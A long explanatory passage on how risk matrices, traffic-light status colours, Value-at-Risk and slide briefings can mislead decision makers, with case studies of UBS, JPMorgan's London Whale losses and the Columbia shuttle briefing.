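Defenders of matrices say they are meant for sorting long lists. Talbot, who has helped build matrix software and so has an interest in it, argues that matrices keep a workshop on track, direct attention to the most serious risks, and work when there is little data. He says a risk in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. He also points out that any method can give two different risks the same rating, and says managers should never allocate money based on the matrix alone.

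He illustrates the value of discussion with an invented but plausible example of a leaking pipe in an office kitchen. The assessors first thought it "unlikely" that anyone would slip and be hurt, but then checked the incident reports and found that it had happened more than seven times in ten years. Having to choose a band made them look for evidence, which was more useful than the rating itself.

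Cox had anticipated the argument about sorting. In a passage quoted on Wolters Kluwer's website, he wrote that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and impact rise together, but that the opposite pattern may be common in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues explain that this happens because organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious accidents, which makes those accidents rare. A company's list of risks is therefore likely to include frequent minor problems along with rare disasters. A matrix can give misleading results for that mixture, though the mixture did little harm in the blood data.

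The argument about data is weaker than it sounds, because an analyst who puts a risk in the 5–25% row and the £10–100 million column has already estimated two ranges. She can multiply the lower ends and the upper ends in a few seconds, and the result, £0.5 million to £25 million, shows the uncertainty that the cell's colour hides. Krisper wants companies to replace matrices with full simulations, which is sensible for a few large risks but too much work for sixty. Matrices are most defensible when the raters have only verbal descriptions to work from and want to decide what to investigate first.

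### Turning amber into green

Many project teams report their status with a single traffic-light colour. Green means on track, amber means there is a problem that the team is handling, and red means that someone more senior must step in. Unlike a matrix, a status report often has no visible axes. The person who chooses the colour may also have to answer for it. Reporting amber leads to questions and perhaps an extra meeting, so that person has a reason to prefer green.

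Suppose the water-heater company reports on its relief valve in this way. The valve is green if the tests rule out a failure rate above 5 percent, amber if they rule out only a rate above 15 percent, and red otherwise. The 30 clean tests in hard water put the upper limit at about 10 percent, so the valve is amber. The department head can turn it green in three ways:

- He can test 30 more valves in hard water. If they all open, the upper limit falls to about 5 percent.
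- He can add the 32 valves that opened in soft water. That makes 62 without a failure and an upper limit of 4.8 percent, but soft-water tests reveal nothing about hard water.
- He can use the failure rate seen in the tests, which is zero, in place of the upper limit.

Of the three, only the extra hard-water tests would give the board new information about the danger, but a director who saw only the colour couldn't tell which he had done.

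Colours may also distort decisions about which risks to reduce. Lowering the chance of supplier failure from 5.1 to 4.9 percent turns the dot from red to yellow and reduces the company's expected loss by £22,000. Lowering the chance of the factory fire from 4.9 to 3 percent reduces the expected loss by £1.9 million, but the dot stays yellow. In experiments by Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Color and Risk Evaluation*, people were sometimes tempted to move a risk across a colour boundary even when another choice was better. The effect didn't appear consistently, and the researchers called their evidence preliminary. The Winton Centre's leaflet, written while the paper was under review, presents the bias with more certainty and adds that highly numerate people were the most likely to show it.

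The warning signs are a colour that improves without a new finding, criteria that change in the same month as the colour, and ambers that turn green just before a launch decision. The board should therefore approve the criteria before the work starts. Each report should give the result behind the colour, the previous colour, and the evidence for any change, and someone outside the project should check it. If the chair interrogates everyone who reports amber and thanks everyone who reports green, people will soon report very little amber.

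### Rules for using a matrix

A matrix is useful for a first sort of a long list of risks, or for starting a discussion among people who have no figures. It is a poor way to choose between two risks in nearby cells, divide a budget, or make a single decision, such as whether to launch a product. In those cases, the analyst should compare the estimates directly. She should also check rare disasters and frequent nuisances by hand, since these are the risks a matrix is most likely to misplace.

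Each likelihood band needs a numerical range and a period, because a 5 percent chance this year is very different from a 5 percent chance over ten years. The numbers given to the levels should rise in proportion to the quantities they represent. In the company's grid, the likelihood levels would be numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, and the impact levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. If the impact bands are described only in words, they should not be numbered, because numbers would suggest a precision that nobody has.

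Proto and colleagues cautiously suggest leaving out colour when the aim is to inform and keeping it when the aim is to prompt action. A board that has agreed to act on every red risk can reasonably keep the colours, provided it chose them itself. Recent research gives little more guidance. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of experiments on colour, reports that 28 of 50 results showed no effect in the best-known group of studies, which examined whether seeing red makes people do worse in tests. Matzen (2025), in *Transparent Risks Revisited*, reports evidence that people read darker colours as higher risk. She studied hazard maps, but it would be prudent not to print a dark green beside a pale yellow.

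Beside the matrix, the analyst should print the estimates behind each dot, at least for the risks near the top and those close to a boundary:

| Risk | Colour | Likelihood in the next year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier fails | Red | 5–8% | £10–15m | £0.5–1.2m | Two managers' judgment |
| Factory fire | Yellow | 3–5% | £80–99m | £2.4–5.0m | Insurer's records for similar factories |

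With these figures, a director can see that the yellow risk has at least twice the expected loss of the red one, and that the evidence for it is better.

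## Reporting risk as one number: Value-at-Risk

A risk committee can read sixty estimates in an afternoon, but not one for each of the many thousands of shares, bonds and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) that a large bank holds. Around 1990 Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of J.P. Morgan, asked for a single page each day showing how much the bank might lose on all its holdings over the next day. He wanted it at 4.15 every afternoon, soon after the New York markets closed.

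His staff couldn't add up what the trading desks reported, because bond traders measured their risk by the effect of a small change in interest rates and currency traders by the size of their holdings. The bank's analysts converted everything into one sum of money with a probability attached, which became known as Value-at-Risk, or VaR. In 1994 J.P. Morgan published its method under the name RiskMetrics. Two years later the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators that sets international banking standards, agreed to let banks use their own VaR models to work out how much capital they needed against trading losses. A lower VaR could then save a bank money by reducing the capital it needed.

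### What the number means

VaR is the loss that will not be exceeded over a set period with a stated probability, called the confidence level. If L is the loss over the period and c is the confidence level, then

VaR = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − c

A one-day 99% VaR of £10 million means the bank should lose more than £10 million on at most one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. The definition sets no limit on the size of those losses.

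A bank should expect to lose more than its one-day 95% VaR about once a month, but people often mistake VaR for the maximum possible loss. The trade-press article *JP Morgan’s internal VAR hit 10-year high in March* describes one-day VaR as "the most the bank can lose" from market movements on any given day, and then gives a figure at 95% confidence.

### Three ways to calculate it

In the historical method, an analyst applies the price changes from each of, say, the last 500 trading days to the bank's current holdings, which produces 500 possible results. Since 1 percent of 500 is five, the 99% VaR is the sixth-largest loss. The method requires no theory about how prices behave, and it preserves the tendency of some prices to fall together. But it can't include a kind of loss that didn't happen in those 500 days. A bank using it in June 2007 would have had data only from mid-2005 onward,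 a period without a banking crisis.

The variance-based method assumes that gains and losses follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the average daily gain is close to zero, the 99% VaR is 2.33 times the standard deviation, a measure of how widely daily results vary. For two holdings with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂,

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

Here ρ is the correlation, which is 1 when the two holdings always move together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. If σ₁ is £1 million and σ₂ is £0.5 million, the VaR is £3.5 million when ρ is 1, £2.8 million when it is 0.2 and £2.0 million when it is −0.5. An analyst who changes her estimate of ρ from 0.2 to −0.5 cuts the reported risk by more than a quarter, even though the holdings are the same.

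This method is fast, but real markets have many more extreme days than a bell curve predicts. In October 1987 American share prices fell by more than 20 percent in one day, at a time when daily changes were typically around 1 percent. Under a bell curve, even a fall of five standard deviations would happen only about once in 14,000 years.

The third method is simulation, often called Monte Carlo. A computer draws thousands of random market movements from a model of how prices behave, recalculates the portfolio's value for each, and ranks the losses. The method handles options and other contracts whose value can change abruptly well, and it can include events that have never happened. But it is slow, and the results depend on a model that few executives could check.

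Two banks with the same holdings can therefore report different VaRs without either making a mistake. A director comparing the two figures needs to know which method each bank used and how much historical data it used.

### Equal VaR, very different losses

Here are two invented portfolios:

| Chance on any one day | Portfolio A loses | Portfolio B loses |
|---|---|---|
| 97.95% | Nothing | Nothing |
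| 2% | £10m | £10m |
| 0.05% | £12m | £500m |

Both have a one-day 99% VaR of £10 million, because the chance of losing more than that is only 0.05 percent. But B loses £500 million about once in eight years. Its trader might be selling other investors insurance against a market crash, which brings in steady income until there is a crash. If the bank limits his VaR and pays him a share of each year's profit, he has good reason to prefer B.

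VaR can also discourage a bank from spreading its risks. Suppose a bond has a 4 percent chance of default, in which case its owner loses 100, and otherwise loses nothing. The chance of any loss is below 5 percent, so the 95% VaR is 0. Now suppose the bank buys two such bonds, from companies whose defaults are independent of each other. The chance that at least one defaults is

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784

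or 7.84 percent. This is above 5 percent, so the VaR of the pair is 100, even though each bond has a VaR of 0. If the bank instead bought two bonds from the same company, it would lose 200 whenever that company defaulted, but the chance of this is still only 4 percent, so the VaR would be 0. A manager who relied on VaR would put all the money into one company.

### Averaging the worst cases

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. It can be written as an average of the VaRs at every confidence level above c:

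ES = (1 / (1 − c)) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from c to 1

For one bond, the worst 5 percent of cases consist of the 4 percent in which it defaults and another 1 percent in which nothing happens:

(4 × 100 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 80

For the pair, both bonds default in 0.16 percent of cases. The other 4.84 percent of the worst 5 percent are cases with one default:

(0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = 103.2

Each of the two bonds has an expected shortfall of 80. These add up to 160, but the expected shortfall of holding both bonds together is only 103.2. If both bonds came from the same company, it would be 160. Expected shortfall is therefore lower when the bank spreads its money, whereas VaR was higher.

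In 1999 the mathematicians Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath set out four conditions for a sensible risk measure, and called a measure that meets all four coherent. First, if one portfolio always loses at least as much as another, its measured risk must be at least as high. Second, doubling every holding must double the measured risk. Third, adding £1 million in cash must reduce the measured risk by £1 million. Fourth, the measured risk of two portfolios together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. VaR meets the first three conditions but can break the fourth, as in the bond example. Expected shortfall meets all four.

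The bonds are an extreme case, chosen so that the default probability falls just below the cut-off. When losses follow a bell curve, VaR meets the fourth condition too. The second condition is debatable because a bank that doubles a very large holding may find it more than twice as hard to sell. Expected shortfall can also obscure a disastrous loss by averaging it with milder ones. At the 99% level, it is £10.1 million for portfolio A and £34.5 million for portfolio B. These figures show that B is riskier but give little indication of a £500 million loss.

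### UBS and the $50 billion that had no VaR

In 2007 and the first half of 2008, the Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion, mostly because of American mortgages. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) found that the bank hadn't known the extent or nature of its exposure until August 2007.

Much of the loss came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools debts such as mortgage-backed bonds and divides the income into slices, the lowest of which absorb losses first. UBS assembled CDOs and sold slices of them, but it kept the top slices, called super senior. These had the highest credit rating, AAA, but paid so little interest that they were hard to sell. By the start of the crisis UBS held about $50 billion of them, and it eventually wrote down $21.7 billion.

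UBS's risk staff gave too much weight to the AAA rating and treated these holdings as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to total VaR. The holdings therefore didn't appear in key internal risk reports. UBS also didn't cap their face value in most business lines. A cap would have limited the holdings regardless of what the model showed.

Senior managers at UBS saw figures that left out positions the bank considered hedged, or insured against loss. Some of these hedges covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses. If UBS had insured all $50 billion this way, the cover would have run out after $1 billion to $2 billion of losses. Yet an executive would have seen the same figure whether the bank had a partly insured holding or none at all.

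The executives also had stress tests, their main tool, in which analysts estimate what the bank would lose in a specified crisis. But UBS based these tests on historical statistics, and staff had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. Both measures also relied on AAA ratings as a sign of safety, so the stress tests were little use as a check on VaR. A figure for total holdings would have been a better check because it didn't depend on the ratings.

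UBS's internal auditors told a risk committee that AAA-rated CDO slices could suddenly lose their protection when markets fell. The committee asked for a closer look at the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. UBS's own researchers were publishing gloomy analyses of the mortgage market, although they didn't expect AAA securities to suffer. Meanwhile, the teams trading CDOs and mortgage securities were asking for higher risk limits, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a summary of the bank's report to shareholders.

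The Commission found no evidence that risk staff had recognised the danger and ignored it. It attributed the losses to a chain of poor decisions, not to VaR alone, and stressed that almost every other bank had made the same errors. As the regulator responsible for UBS, it had some interest in calling the crisis hard to foresee, and it admitted that supervisors had missed the risk too. But its account of the reports is damaging to UBS even if nobody could have predicted the crisis, because telling the board that the bank owned $50 billion of one kind of security did not require a forecast.

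### The London Whale

The next famous failure happened at JPMorgan Chase, the successor to Weatherstone's bank. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out and ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether companies default on their debts. Bruno Iksil traded these derivatives in London, in positions so large that other traders nicknamed him the London Whale.

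In early 2012 the bank wanted the portfolio to tie up less capital. Selling positions would have been costly, so the traders added new ones meant to offset them. A March 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

In January the CIO exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the CIO switched to a new VaR model, which lowered its reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach without reducing the risk. The CIO was also exceeding other limits, and Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches between January and April.

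The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the model's developer had never built a VaR model before, and that he ran it on a series of spreadsheets into which someone had to copy data by hand. The bank's model reviewers approved it despite these weaknesses, and the task force found some evidence that they had rushed because of pressure from the CIO.

One formula in the spreadsheets was also wrong. To measure how much a rate had changed, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which is twice as large. This halved every change the formula measured. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8 percent, instead of 10/105, or 9.5 percent. The task force thought the error had probably lowered the VaR, but it may not have caused the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million,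 because the new model also differed from the old one in other ways.

The bank also had a comprehensive risk measure, which estimates the loss over a year at 99.9% confidence. In early March it indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion. Peter Weiland, the CIO's head of market risk, dismissed the result as "garbage". A VaR of $66 million and a possible loss of $6.3 billion can both be correct, because the VaR covers a single day rather than a year and uses a different confidence level. But a reader who saw both figures would at least have asked why they were so far apart.

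On 13 April, after newspapers had reported on the trades, Dimon called the matter a "tempest in a teapot". That day the bank reported that the CIO's average VaR for the quarter was $67 million. On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. According to the SEC, the American securities regulator, the bank announced a trading loss of about $2 billion on the same day, and the loss later grew to nearly $6 billion. The Senate report put the final loss at at least $6.2 billion. This was close to the figure Weiland had rejected, though one outcome can't show that a 99.9% estimate was accurate. The bank survived easily, and JPMorgan Chase's *Third Consecutive Year of Record Net Income* reports a profit of $21.3 billion for 2012.

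JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), an early presentation of the bank's findings, blamed the CIO's poor judgment, execution and escalation. The bank said staff had sincerely believed that the old VaR model overstated the risk. The Senate investigators, by contrast, accused the bank of playing down the danger by raising limits and changing models when it should have cut its positions. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, doubted the task force's independence, noting that its view of Dimon's responsibility matched Dimon's own.

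For the new model, though, which account is right matters less than it seems. A sincere belief that the old figures were too high would be a good reason to test a new model, but not to adopt it during a limit breach without showing readers both results. If the report had shown both figures, a senior manager could have seen that the risk hadn't halved overnight, even without knowing anyone's motive.

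### In defence of VaR

VaR's defenders point out that it was designed to estimate how large losses can get on an ordinary bad day, not in the worst case, and that a bank should use stress tests to learn about catastrophes. For ordinary losses, VaR lets an executive compare a currency desk with a bond desk, set both desks' limits in the same unit, and notice when one of them starts taking more risk.

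A bank can also check VaR against its actual losses, unlike a colour or a score in a risk matrix. In a backtest, the bank counts the days on which it lost more than its VaR, called breaches. A correct one-day 99% model should have two or three breaches in 250 trading days. The Basel Committee's 1996 rules put a model with up to four breaches in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone and ten or more in a red zone, and required more capital as the breaches increased.

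This is an advantage, but the test is weak. If breaches are independent, a correct model has about an 11 percent chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck, and a model that allows twice as many breaches as it should has a 44 percent chance of staying in it.

JPMorgan's recent record shows how much judgment the test requires. Global Trading's *Dimon’s ‘fabulous’ traders lost $203m on two days in Q1* reports that the bank had two breaches in the last quarter of 2024 and two more in the first quarter of 2025. A correct model would produce four or more breaches in six months only about 4 percent of the time. That is a reason to examine the model, but it doesn't prove the model is faulty, because journalists write about the quarters with breaches and not the many quarters without them.

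The count of breaches also leaves out how large the losses were. *JP Morgan logs two VAR breaches as trading revenue slumps* reports that in the last quarter of 2024, one loss was 108 percent of the estimate and the other was 262 percent. Each counts as one breach, but a board should be much more interested in the second.

The defence is convincing for portfolios that a bank trades every day, whose prices it can observe and whose past losses cover a wide range of conditions. It didn't apply to UBS's super-senior CDOs, which were hard to sell and had never been through a housing downturn of this kind. And if the stress tests stay in another department's report, a director sees only the VaR, and being told afterwards that it was never a worst case is of limited help to her.

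### Basel's slow move to expected shortfall

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee rewrote its rules for trading risk in the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book. It adopted the new standard in 2016 and finished revising it in 2019. Banks that use their own models must replace 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall, base it on a period of severe market stress, and assume that some assets take much longer to sell than others.

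Lowering the percentage from 99% to 97.5% keeps the new figure comparable with the old. If losses follow a bell curve, the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 99% VaR of 2.33. The new figure is noticeably higher than the old one only for a portfolio with unusually large extreme losses, which the Committee wanted it to detect.

Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than VaR because it depends on the few worst days. In a year of 250 trading days, the worst 2.5 percent are only about six. It is also harder to backtest, because the bank has to compare an average instead of counting breaches. The Basel rules therefore still use VaR to check the models, even where expected shortfall determines the capital requirement.

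Adoption is far from complete. Canada and Japan are among the places that have introduced the standard, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The United States published a new proposal on 19 March 2026 without a starting date. Britain plans to apply the standardised method, which uses regulators' formulas, from 2027 and the new rules on internal models from 2028. Under a draft law described in Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft SI the Capital Requirements Regulation (Market Risk Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026* (2026), British banks could keep using their existing models during 2027.

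The European Union has twice postponed the start of the new capital framework for trading risk, most recently to 1 January 2027. In June 2026 the Commission adopted temporary relief that would last until the end of 2029. It includes an optional multiplier to cancel out increases in a bank's capital requirement, and it would let banks run their internal models weekly instead of daily. Under the Commission's text, the framework applies from 2027 in softened form, although Invezz's *EU extends timeline for trading risk capital framework by three years* (2026) calls this a three-year postponement. The relief isn't final, because member states or the European Parliament could veto it within six months. In August the EBA (2026), the EU's banking authority, noted that both were still examining it.

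Even where the rules are in force, many banks won't calculate expected shortfall for their regulators, because only banks with approved internal models have to. The Commission reports that very few banks anywhere have adopted these models so far. Its reasons for delay mostly concern competition with foreign banks and the practical difficulty of the models, and don't suggest that regulators have decided VaR was the better measure.

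### What to print beside the number

A bank can improve its board report without waiting for its regulator, because public disclosures already contain much of what is needed. JPMorgan Chase's *Regulatory Capital Disclosures* for the end of 2013 include VaR, a version of it based on stressed markets, and a chart comparing estimates with actual daily gains and losses. A board report would be more useful if it showed the most important of these on the same page as the headline VaR figure.

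Anyone who reports a single score, whether for a bank's losses or an AI model's abilities, should print these details beside it:

- the period, the confidence level and the method;
- how bad things could get beyond the number, from expected shortfall and at least one stress test that doesn't share the main model's assumptions;
- the size of the holdings before hedges, and anything the model leaves out or treats as riskless;
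- recent breaches, with the size of each loss;
- any change to the model or the limit, with the result under both the old and new versions.

The last item matters most when the number has just improved. For at least a few months after a change, the bank should run both models and have someone outside the trading desk explain the difference. None of this corrects a figure built on incomplete or inaccurate position data, but it all fits in a short paragraph:

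> Our one-day 99% VaR is £20 million, based on the last 500 trading days. We expect to lose more than that two or three times a year. In the past year we did so three times, losing £23 million, £31 million and £58 million. We changed the model this month, and under the old one today's figure would be £34 million, above our limit of £30 million. The VaR leaves out £9 billion of AAA-rated mortgage securities, because the model treats them as riskless. If their price fell by 10 percent, we would lose £900 million, and our hedges would cover at most £200 million of it.

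## Choosing slides or a written memo: the Columbia briefing

Readers of a single number such as VaR can miss the model's limits unless someone prints them beside it. In January 2003, the engineers who assessed the damage to the space shuttle Columbia did write down their model's most important limit, but at the bottom of a crowded slide. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. Critics of presentation software have since cited the slide as a reason to write memos instead.

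### A large piece of foam and a model for small ones

About 82 seconds after launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the foam broke through the carbon panels protecting the wing's front edge from heat. During re-entry, very hot air entered through the hole and melted the aluminium structure inside.

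Nobody knew about the hole during the flight. Analysts noticed the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had clearly shown where the foam hit. According to *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report on NASA's decisions, engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team and spent a week estimating the damage.

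Boeing's engineers made two estimates of the foam's size, 20 by 20 by 2 inches (800 cubic inches) and 20 by 16 by 6 inches (1,920 cubic inches). They thought it had hit the wing at about 750 feet per second, or 511 miles per hour, and at an angle of less than 20 degrees. They then used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will cut into the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside:

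p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρₚ^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the cut, L and d are the foam's length and diameter, and ρₚ is its density. V is the part of the foam's speed directed straight into the tile, and V₀ is the speed it needs to break the tile's hard coating. S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. The formula gives an answer for foam of any size, but engineers had checked it only against pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, because they didn't believe anything larger could hit the shuttle.

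Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium skin. The team discounted this result because Crater had overpredicted damage in tests with small pieces and didn't account for the tile's stronger lower layer. Those were reasons to expect less damage than predicted, but they didn't show how much less to expect from a piece hundreds of times larger than those tested.

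The engineers assessed the carbon panels in much the same way. A similar formula, based on tests with ice, predicted that debris would go through a panel at any angle above 15 degrees. In the one scenario where the foam hit a panel, the angle was 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the team judged that a panel would survive a strike at up to 21 degrees. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody analysed the panels further.

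### Three requests for pictures

Photographs from military cameras could have reduced much of this uncertainty. On 17 January the head of the film analysts asked a shuttle manager to get some. On 21 January a manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran shuttle operations, asked another NASA manager what getting them would require. That afternoon the assessment team told its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to make a request as well. He e-mailed his superiors in NASA's engineering directorate, asking whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. He wrote that without better pictures, the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible".

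The second NASA manager had already phoned the Defense Department on 21 January to ask what getting images would involve. The next morning the first manager asked the department to start planning, and it began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. They all said no, but she never asked the assessment team. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Rocha's e-mail had gone through the engineering directorate instead of the mission's chain of command, so shuttle managers thought engineers would like the images but the flight didn't need them.

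The team then heard that it would have to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures. It wanted them to find out whether the damage was dangerous, but now it had to prove the danger first. The burden of proof had switched, as it had on the Challenger call. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he didn't send it because he was unwilling to jump the chain of command. (NASA later adopted a formal procedure for dissent.) On 23 January the team considered adding a slide about the pictures to its presentation, then dropped the idea.

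Ham also believed that nobody could do anything about serious damage. NASA later studied the question for the investigators and found that a rescue was conceivable. Staff working around the clock could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready to launch on 10 February. Columbia's crew could have survived until 15 February, when the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from their air would have run out. But the plan was difficult, and it assumed that managers knew of catastrophic damage before 22 January.

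### The briefing of 24 January

At 7 a.m. on 24 January the team presented its findings to Don McCormack, who managed the mission's engineering support room. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. The presenters stressed that they didn't know where the foam had hit and that they had used Crater far outside its tested range. They concluded that their limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight.

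An hour later McCormack summarised this aloud for the Mission Management Team, without the slides. He said there might be significant tile damage but that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, its angle and where it had hit. He described Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool" but didn't mention that nobody had tested it on such a large piece of foam. Ham asked whether this meant there was no catastrophic damage and NASA would only have to replace some tiles, and McCormack agreed.

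The engineers had said that their analysis did not show a danger, and the managers now believed it had shown that there was no danger. These claims are different, because an analysis can fail to show a danger simply because it is too weak to detect one. Nobody at the meeting asked for a technical paper, and the official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

### The slide, line by line

The best-known slide from the 7 a.m. briefing had a title and ten lines of text, arranged in six levels. The investigators reprinted it with comments by Edward Tufte, the design critic whose graph of the Challenger data is discussed above.

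| What the engineers wrote, in order | What a manager needed to know |
|---|---|
| Title: "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" | "Conservatism" described the choice of model, not the damage to Columbia |
| They reviewed the foam tests behind Crater, along with other test data | The tests used pieces of 3 cubic inches or less |
| Crater overpredicted penetration of the tile coating "significantly" | By how much, and whether it would do so for a large piece |
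| Whether foam breaks the coating depends on its speed straight into the tile | How fast this piece was moving in that direction |
| That speed varies with the foam's size, and is 200 feet per second for 3 cubic inches | The speed for a piece of 1,920 cubic inches |
| Soft foam needs "significant" energy to break the hard coating | Whether this piece had enough |
| Tests show that "it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" | "It" meant damage to the tiles |
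| Once through the coating, foam can cause "significant" damage | Whether that could include losing the shuttle |
| Small changes in energy can cause "significant" tile damage | How rough the estimate of energy was |
| The flight was "significantly" outside the test database | Nobody had tested the model in these conditions |
| The foam's volume was 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests | This piece was 640 times as large |

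The word "significant" or "significantly" appears five times on the slide. Tufte pointed out that its meaning ranges from a detectable effect in a barely relevant test, to a 640-fold difference, to damage that would kill everyone on board. The engineers gave the figures behind the 640-fold difference only in the last line and left the reader to do the division. Later analysis put the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times the size of the test pieces. Even Boeing's smaller estimate of 800 cubic inches would make it more than 260 times as large.

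The line about speed contained another warning, but few managers could have noticed it because the slide left out the foam's speed, its angle and the trigonometry needed to combine them. Foam that hits at 750 feet per second and an angle of 20 degrees is moving at about 257 feet per second perpendicular to the tile, which is above the 200 feet per second that a small piece needed to break the coating. The engineers thought the angle was below 20 degrees, but any angle above about 15.5 degrees would have put the foam over that threshold.

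Tufte suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" as a more accurate title. The investigators agreed that a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at risk. They also complained that NASA officials kept giving them slides when they expected technical reports. They considered the "endemic use" of slides in place of technical papers a sign of poor technical communication at NASA.

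NASA was slow to change. The Return to Flight Task Group checked whether the agency had followed the investigators' recommendations. Its *Final Report* (2005) found that engineers still recorded many decisions, and the reasons for them, only in slides or e-mails. Some requirements existed only in a presentation that someone had approved with a covering letter. The group accepted slides as talking points for a meeting, but not as a replacement for formal engineering documents.

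### Was the software to blame?

Tufte went further in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (2003), a discussion on his website, where he called PowerPoint "inherently defective". He had studied several thousand slides and found that they generally conveyed information worse than other methods did. He argued that the alternative explanation was that nearly all PowerPoint users were stupid and nearly all users of other methods were not.

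Several readers disagreed. Karl Keller, a communications consultant, said that an unclear "it" would be just as unclear in a word-processed document, and that drawing comfort from tests on tiny pieces of foam would be just as illogical there. David Glover, an advertising writer, showed that bullet points could convey the message. He used three: the tests used small pieces, the foam was much larger, and "We don't know how much damage this could cause." On the next slide, he recommended finding out by any available means. Glover's version was much clearer than Boeing's, although he wrote that the foam was 10 to 20 times larger than the test pieces, when it was several hundred times larger.

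Tufte's choice between bad software and stupid users also leaves out other explanations. People may use slides because they are short of time, or because their managers accept them in place of a report. Paul Byron Pattak, who had advised government commissions, wrote in the same discussion that a briefing counts as something delivered, even when it commits nobody to anything. The problem also seems to be older than PowerPoint, since Tufte quoted Feynman's complaint about the "little goddam bullets" in NASA's 1986 Challenger briefings, which took place before the software went on sale.

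The investigators' evidence partly supports Tufte. They found that the headings, layout and bullet sizes on the slide emphasised what managers already believed, and that McCormack came away thinking the analysis was rigorous. His summary influenced a decision on 29 January, when two officials at NASA headquarters discussed an offer of military images. They agreed to accept it only if taking the pictures didn't interfere with other work, because the Mission Management Team had found no danger to the flight. Nobody took any pictures. A clearer briefing five days earlier might have changed their answer, although by then a rescue would have been harder.

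But most of the evidence is against blaming the slides. In *Beautiful Evidence*, quoted in a university writing exercise (Wadler, 2013, *Professional Issues Assessment 3*), Tufte blames the loss of the images on the optimism of three Boeing reports, 28 slides in all. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ham stopped the main request for images on 22 January, two days before the briefing. Shuttle managers had already said on 17 January, before any analysis had started, that the strike was not a safety problem. A trusted tile expert who was not an expert on the carbon panels then kept reassuring them.

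Plain writing didn't change their minds either. On 22 January Ham asked by e-mail whether she could say that foam would never endanger the shuttle. Lambert Austin, a senior NASA engineering manager, began his reply with "NO". He explained that foam could cause damage leading to structural failure during re-entry and named the carbon panels as one of the critical areas. This warning was in prose and reached the right person, but Ham didn't revive the request for images.

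Another problem is that the slide was about the wing's tiles, but the foam had broken a carbon panel, and the team's briefing hardly covered the panels. Managers who read a perfect rewrite of the slide would have learned that the tile analysis was unreliable, but nothing about the place where the hole was. The readers who blamed the reasoning, the misuse of Crater and the managers' prior beliefs have the better explanation of the accident.

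The investigators' narrower complaint, that slides had replaced technical papers, is easier to defend. Anyone writing a paper on the strike would have had to explain why a formula based on ice supported the claim about the panels. Boeing's more experienced Crater analysts worked in California and took no part in the analysis, but they could have read the paper and objected. The engineer who ran Crater in Houston had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to this piece of foam.

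### What experiments can settle

One of Tufte's readers asked for controlled evidence that slides work worse than other methods. Tufte compared PowerPoint to an untested drug and called the investigators' experience "a fairly clean test". Their experience wasn't a test, because nobody gave a second group of managers the same findings in a memo.

*Does a presentation's medium affect its message?* (2017), by Moulton, Türkay and Kosslyn, reports the experiment closest to a boardroom presentation. They randomly assigned about 150 people to prepare a business presentation using PowerPoint, Prezi (software that zooms around one large canvas), or no visual aids. The presenters then spoke live to about 150 others, who played executives. In a second experiment, more than 1,000 people watched recordings online. Audiences rated PowerPoint about as highly as speech alone, and rated Prezi, whose maker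 funded the work, above both. The researchers found some evidence that the format affected what people concluded about the business, but none that it affected how much they remembered or understood.
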